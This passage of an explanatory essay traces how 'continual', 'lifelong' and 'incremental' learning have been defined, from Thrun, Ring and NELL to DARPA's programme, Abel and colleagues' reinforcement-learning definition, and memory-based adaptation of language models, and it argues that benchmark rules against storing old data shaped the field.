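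Others arrange the terms in a hierarchy. *Class-incremental learning* (2020) describes incremental learning as a type of continual learning in which labelled data arrive in chunks, and continual learning as one characteristic of a lifelong learning system. It acknowledges that researchers often blur these distinctions. DARPA, the US defence research agency, used a similar hierarchy when it set up its Lifelong Learning Machines programme. In slides from July 2018, DARPA (2018) listed continual learning as one of five capabilities such a machine needs, and defined it as learning while in operation. It put retaining earlier tasks under another capability, adaptation. Most papers on neural networks since 2016 instead use "continual" to mean not forgetting earlier tasks, and treat learning in operation as optional.

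### What each definition requires

The differences are clearer if we ask the same questions about each programme. The last column describes common practice, which varies.

| | Incremental learning, 1980s | Thrun, 1995–96 | Ring, 1994–2005 | NELL | Usual benchmark since 2016 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| May the learner keep old data? | yes, and ID5R does | yes, all of them | yes in the 2005 theory, but CHILD keeps no dataset | yes | few or none |
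| Does someone mark off the tasks? | there is only one | yes | no | yes, but NELL learns them side by side | usually, at least in training |
| Must the learner act? | no | no | yes | no | no |
| Must skills build on one another? | no | earlier tasks must help later ones | yes, with growing complexity | yes, in stages | no |
| Do researchers test forgetting? | no | no | Ring did once, but his definition doesn't require it | only indirectly, by comparing versions | yes |
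| Is there an end? | when examples stop arriving | no fixed end | no | no | after the last task |

No two columns match. The oldest sense differs most from the rest because it involves a single task, though it survives in Wang and colleagues' survey as "instance-incremental learning". The benchmarks in the last column also differ from what many of their users say they want. *A continual learning survey* (2019) describes an ideal learner that needs no task boundaries, transfers knowledge in both directions, uses a constant amount of memory, and forgets only trivial things. Such a learner is much closer to Ring's agent than to a network that learns five pairs of digits.

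Thrun's shoe recogniser counts as a lifelong learner but not, under some definitions, as a continual one. It used data from earlier tasks to learn a new one from fewer examples, which is lifelong learning as Thrun and Mitchell meant it. But Wang and colleagues define a continual learner as one with "no or limited access to old training samples", and Thrun's method kept every sample. Ring's definition also excludes it, because it took no actions.

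Van de Ven and colleagues trained five separate networks, one for each pair of digits. Learning a new pair could not make the networks forget earlier ones, but the first four pairs also did not help with learning the fifth. The networks would rank near the top of a benchmark for forgetting, but Thrun and Mitchell would not have called them lifelong learners.

The usual measures can tell such cases apart, provided that researchers report more than one. Let a(k, j) be the accuracy on task j after the learner has been trained on task k. With k tasks learned so far, Wang and colleagues give these definitions:

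average accuracy = (1/k) Σ a(k, j), over all tasks j

backward transfer = [1/(k − 1)] Σ [a(k, j) − a(j, j)], over the tasks before the last

forward transfer = [1/(k − 1)] Σ [a(j, j) − ã(j)], over the tasks after the first

Here ã(j) is the accuracy of a new network trained on task j alone. Backward transfer is negative if the learner forgets. Suppose that a new network would score 80% on each of three tasks, and compare two invented learners:

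| | Score on each task when first learned | Scores at the end | Average accuracy | Backward transfer | Forward transfer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three separate networks | 80, 80, 80 | 80, 80, 80 | 80.0 | 0 | 0 |
| One shared network | 80, 88, 92 | 62, 78, 92 | 77.3 | −14 | +10 |

The separate networks have higher average accuracy, but the shared network is better at using earlier tasks to help with later ones, which is what interested Thrun and Mitchell. Which is the better "continual learner" depends on whether the old tasks will come back.

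Khetarpal and colleagues doubt that a continual learner must perform well on everything it has ever learned. They point out that someone who learned tennis as a child may play badly decades later without practice. They think it is also important to adapt quickly and to build on whatever earlier behaviour is relevant now.

### Aims beyond remembering

Khetarpal and colleagues start from Ring's definition. They adapt several of his seven properties and add two: the learner should retain its earlier abilities and recover quickly after a change. They also compare continual learning with related fields such as transfer learning, which they describe as already involving several settings, several skills and tasks that change over time. Continual learning adds the requirements to learn during operation and to use limited resources sustainably.

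DeepMind researchers, including Andrei Rusu and Razvan Pascanu, who had helped introduce elastic weight consolidation, had drawn a similar conclusion about neural networks in general. *Embracing Change* (Hadsell, Rao and colleagues, 2020; reprinted in *Enabling Continual Learning in Neural Networks*, 2022) says that research proposals often prioritise reducing forgetting, although many applications need much more. The learner should also manage with little access to old tasks, grow slowly if at all, adapt and recover fast, remain able to learn, transfer knowledge forwards and backwards, and do without task labels.

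They use the example of a household robot that learns to wash dishes, then tidy, then do the laundry. Nobody can program it at the factory for every home. Learning to sweep should help it learn to mop, and ideally learning to mop should improve its sweeping.

These aims conflict because a model of fixed size can't retain everything from an endless sequence of tasks. If the robot has room for 1,000 facts and each new chore requires ten, its memory is full after 100 chores, and it must then forget something or add capacity. Hadsell and colleagues therefore suggest fast recovery as an alternative to perfect recall. (Ring had measured something like this when he returned his agents to maze 1.) They conclude that the right compromise depends on the application, which makes it hard to study continual learning in isolation.

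Verwimp and colleagues reviewed 77 papers from four large conferences in 2022 and 2023 to see how far research had moved towards such aims. All but three limited the number of old examples a method could store, and most stored none. More than half did not mention how much computation their methods needed. Yet companies that do not use continual learning usually retrain on all the data, old and new, and some large models take more than 10,000 days of processor time to train. For a company retraining such a model, computation may be a tighter limit than storage.

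They then describe practical problems with different limits. Correcting a single wrong fact in a model doesn't inherently restrict memory, but it should take little computation and leave other knowledge intact. A robot vacuum cleaner that has to adapt to one home without sending pictures of it to the manufacturer has little memory or computing power. They also discuss adapting a model to one user or profession, speeding up regular retraining, and reinforcement learning.

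One of their examples is a language model trained on news from 1969 to 2017. It did badly on news from 2018 and 2019, partly because of new names and words such as "MeToo". Updating it on new articles reduced its perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts text, by 10% on those two years, but raised it by 5% on earlier ones. The update made the model worse if every year counts equally, but better for someone who only wants to read today's news.

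DARPA's programme, announced in 2017, had the broadest aims. DARPA's *Researchers Selected to Develop Novel Approaches to Lifelong Machine Learning* (2018) sets the goal of systems that adapt continually to new circumstances without forgetting. The slides add goal-driven perception (choosing what to attend to in light of the mission), selective plasticity (which includes determining when to learn), and safety and monitoring. In its launch statement, DARPA said it wanted a system that improves with experience but stays within limits it cannot override, a requirement that none of the definitions in the table above mentions.

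The programme's definition became narrower once researchers had to test it. *A Domain-Agnostic Approach for Characterization of Lifelong Learning Systems* (2023) presents lifelong learning as the ability to "learn and retain knowledge of multiple tasks over its operational lifetime", and gives five measures:

- performance maintenance, or avoiding catastrophic forgetting;
- forward transfer;
- backward transfer;
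- relative performance, compared with a specialist trained on one task;
- sample efficiency, or how well the system uses its experience compared with that specialist.

The last two measures, relative performance and sample efficiency, are useful additions. A driving program that ends up 90% as good as a specialist after 40% of the practice falls short on relative performance but does well on sample efficiency. The programme applied its measures in several settings, including a driving simulator and the video game StarCraft. None of the five measures covers goal-driven perception or safety, so a system could score well on all of them and still lack two of the capabilities on DARPA's original list.

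### Agents that never stop adapting

A list of desirable properties doesn't determine which problems are continual. David Abel and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to do so for reinforcement learning in *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (NeurIPS 2023). Informally, they call a problem continual if the best agents never stop learning.

"A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning" starts with a set of simple behaviours called a basis. A basis might contain every policy that a given neural network can represent, one for each setting of its weights. A learning rule picks a member of the basis after each new experience. An agent stops learning if, after some possible history, it behaves like one fixed member forever. The agent is a continual learner if this never happens, and the problem is continual if all of the best agents are continual learners.

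For example, suppose a prize is behind one of two doors, left or right. At each step the agent opens one door and receives 1 if the prize is there and 0 otherwise. Before the next step, the prize moves to the other door with probability 0.01. The basis has two members, "always open left" and "always open right".

1. Either fixed behaviour is right half of the time in the long run, so it earns 0.5 per step.
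2. Another agent opens the door where the prize was last. After a failure it knows that the prize was behind the other door, so it is wrong only when the prize has just moved. It earns 0.99 per step.
3. No agent can do better, because nothing predicts when the prize will move.

The problem is continual because the best agents keep switching between the two members of the basis as long as the prize keeps moving.

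Abel and colleagues ran a larger version with Q-learning. Their agents moved around a grid that had a 0.001 probability at each step of changing into another of ten worlds with different walls and rewards. The agents couldn't see which world they were in. One kept a constant learning rate of 0.1, and the other gradually reduced its learning rate to zero. The agent with the constant rate collected more reward on average over 250 runs.

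Suppose an action has earned 1 on each of 100 tries and then starts to earn 0. An agent that keeps a plain average, in which each new result counts for less than the one before, needs another 100 tries before its estimate falls to 0.5. With a constant learning rate of 0.1, the estimate shrinks by a tenth on each try and is below 0.5 after seven. The shrinking rate is the right choice if the world never changes, an assumption the definition is meant to exclude.

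Abel and colleagues say that learning to classify is not a continual problem if one fixed classifier gives the best answer for ever. The most familiar benchmark in continual learning splits the ten digits into five pairs. A single network that recognises all ten would do perfectly on every pair and could then stop learning, so the benchmark does not qualify unless the network is too small to hold the solution. The ImageNet test by Dohare and colleagues probably does qualify, because the same class can need a different answer in different pairs.

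The most obvious objection is that the result depends on the choice of basis. If we add a third member, "open the door where the prize was last", to the basis in the example, the best agent behaves like one fixed member from the start. The problem is then no longer continual, although neither the doors nor the agent has changed. Abel and colleagues prove that almost any continual problem becomes an ordinary one under some other basis.

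They reply that any definition involving "learning" and "convergence" will probably need some arbitrary reference point. They add that the choice is limited in practice, because designers can build only networks of a certain size and train them in certain ways. This is a fair reply when two researchers use the same network, but it means that a problem can stop being continual when a larger computer makes a larger network possible.

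The example raises two further difficulties that Abel and colleagues don't discuss. An agent that alternates for ever between opening left and right, ignoring the results, never settles on a member of the basis, so it counts as a continual learning agent even though it learns nothing and earns 0.5. The definition of a continual problem avoids this difficulty because it considers only the best agents. But the best agent here remembers one fact and never develops a more complex skill, so it would not satisfy Ring. The definition also allows an agent to forget everything about a world each time it leaves.

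*Position*, from June 2026, applies the same definition to systems in use. Companies usually train a system, fix it, deploy it, and perhaps train a replacement later. By that definition, they are solving a series of separate problems, each with a stopping point. A system that receives feedback while running should keep adapting if no fixed behaviour it can reach is the best one. The paper acknowledges that this conclusion depends on the set of policies and the learning rule. For example, a network whose learning rate falls to zero stops changing, while one that adjusts its own learning rate may never stop.

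### A model with fixed weights and a notebook

Large language models have made the dispute over these terms a practical one. Suppose a programming assistant with fixed weights finds on Monday that a company's tests fail unless the database starts first, and writes this in a file. On Tuesday it reads the file and avoids the mistake. It has clearly become more useful, but people disagree about whether it has learned continually.

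Some researchers have already widened the term to include such systems. *Towards Lifelong Learning of Large Language Models* (2024) treats retrieval and tool use as a separate category of lifelong learning, based on external knowledge, alongside methods that continue training the model. *Tell Me What To Learn* (2026) describes memory modules as an approach to "continual adaptation" that leaves the core weights unchanged, and describes looking up stored examples as adaptation without additional training.

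*Delta N-gram*, from October 2026, goes further and argues that a model learning over a long period should write new knowledge only into a memory table and keep the main network fixed. Its starting point is that every write "is paid for by what it disturbs". The original table T⁰ also stays fixed, and new knowledge goes into a patch Δ, so the model reads T⁰ + Δ. For each position in the text, the writer produces a target value v and a gate β, which sets how far to move towards the target. In the standard form of this update, known as the delta rule, an entry m in the table changes as follows:

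m ← m + β(v − m)

An entry of 0.2 with a target of 1.0 and a gate of 0.5 becomes 0.6, and entries with other addresses don't change.

The paper compares two kinds of writer. One processes new text using only the original table, so it can't use anything it stored earlier. The other reads its current memory as it writes, so it could connect a news report with a person it had stored the week before. The paper says that long-term continual learning ultimately needs this ability. However, the writes must then happen one after another, and a bad entry can influence later ones. NELL's designers would have recognised both the benefit of building on stored entries and the risk of spreading errors.

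Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, and his former student Khurram Javed take the other side. They have started a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. According to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, a page introducing an interview with them, Sutton considers language models roughly a quarter of intelligence. The two argue that the world is so much more complex than any agent that the agent's approximations will always need updating, which they call the big world hypothesis. Sutton also calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation, a method that replaces little-used units in a network.

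If the hypothesis is right, a notebook can postpone the problem but may not solve it. The assistant can write down that the database must start first, but it is much less clear that it can write down what a good programmer gains from ten years of practice. A fixed network can also use its notes only as well as its old training allows. Space is limited too. A model that can read a million tokens (words or pieces of words) at once and produces 50,000 tokens of experience a day fills that space in 20 days. After that it has to summarise, discard, or search an outside store, and a search can miss relevant information.

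However, the evidence on changing the weights is not encouraging so far. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) updated a language model with six sets of facts in sequence. After five further updates, the model retained only 19.3% of its recall of the first set. When half of the training material for each later update came from earlier sets, it retained 84.8%. Averaged over all six sets, recall at the end was 31.0% with this rehearsal and 12.6% without. Even with rehearsal, recall was only about half of what the model achieved when it trained on all six sets together.

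Rehearsal also didn't stop the model from getting worse at taking in new facts. Immediately after training on each set, it could recall 54.8% of the first set but only about 18% of the sixth, with or without rehearsal. A notebook neither loses old facts nor gets worse at taking in new ones. Sutton's confidence that forgetting is curable rests on a method that Dohare and colleagues tested on much smaller networks, and mainly for the ability to keep learning, so it is too early to extend that confidence to models of this kind.

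The older definitions give the assistant with the notebook different results:

- Thrun and Mitchell would probably have accepted it, as long as the notes made later tasks easier. Thrun's own recogniser depended on stored data.
- Ring's definition might admit it if the assistant kept combining simple procedures in its notes into more complex ones. But its network, like Xavier's action models, would have stopped learning.
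- On many benchmarks since 2016 it would break the rules by storing old material.

By the definition of Abel and colleagues, both sides can be right, depending on the choice of basis. If the basis consists of all settings of the weights, the assistant has settled on one member and is not a continual learner. If each member is the same network with a different set of notes, the assistant moves to a new member whenever it rewrites the file and may never stop, which would make it a continual learner. The dispute is therefore partly about whether the notes count as part of the learner, and no experiment can decide that. Researchers can, however, test whether notes can replace practice by giving both kinds of system the same long series of tasks and measuring whether later tasks get easier.

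Weights and notes are also becoming harder to tell apart. The table in *Delta N-gram* is part of the model, as were the memory slots that Lin and colleagues trained. *In-Cell Learning* changes the weights but is designed to leave the published model's file unchanged.

### Have the words done any harm?

Confusion over these terms has also damaged the field's knowledge of its own history. In a review mainly about forgetting, Parisi and colleagues cite Thrun and Mitchell's 1995 paper when they introduce continual learning as a long-standing challenge. But that paper was about transfer between a robot's tasks, and a reader looking for early evidence on forgetting would learn more from McCloskey and Cohen.

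Searching by name also misses relevant papers. Verwimp and colleagues found their 77 papers by searching for titles containing "incremental", "continual", "forgetting", "lifelong" or "catastrophic". That was sensible for conferences in 2022 and 2023, but the same search would miss older papers such as Thrun's *Is Learning The n-th Thing Any Easier Than Learning The First?*, from 1996, and *Toward an Architecture for Never-Ending Language Learning*, which introduced NELL in 2010. Chen and Liu's history of lifelong learning had similar gaps, probably for a similar reason.

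It is harder to show that the names have distorted experiments, because the worst known mismatches occur under a single name. Van de Ven and colleagues say that "subtle, but often important" differences between tests make methods hard to compare, even on the same data. In their experiment, EWC was nearly perfect or almost useless on the same pictures, depending on whether the network was told which pair of classes it was looking at, and they called every version "incremental learning". The recall figures with and without rehearsal in *In-Cell Learning* also come from one model and one sequence of facts. *Jointly exploring client drift and catastrophic forgetting in dynamic learning* reports that even the definition of when data are available "varies widely between papers and authors".

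Stating the conditions of each experiment would prevent these problems, but giving each programme its own name would not. Wang and colleagues list eight settings by what the learner receives in training and whether it knows the task in testing. Readers who know both facts can see when two results are not comparable. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) does something similar for language models by having every method learn the same facts in the same order and answer the same questions. Other tests of editing a model's facts usually apply the updates in bulk.

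A more serious criticism is that "continual learning" came to include a rule against keeping data, which shaped what people built. *Continual Learning* (2020), a study of replay, says this kind of "false prohibition" harms the field, and values properties like graceful forgetting only if they improve something else, such as final performance or speed. *Forget Forgetting* (2025) objects that methods that replay old examples are usually limited to a small percentage of the data, and proposes tests in which memory is plentiful and computation is limited.

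The rule against storing old data makes sense when a hospital has to delete its patients' scans or a small device lacks the storage. But nothing prevents a laboratory from keeping 70,000 pictures of digits, and a method that does better only because competing methods are barred from storing them loses that advantage outside the test. The results from the 77 conference papers suggest that the rule had become a habit. The name probably helped it spread, since a newcomer to "continual learning" would find the rule in nearly every paper. Benchmarks and the wish to compare with earlier results are at least as likely a cause, and nobody has tried to separate their effect from that of the name.
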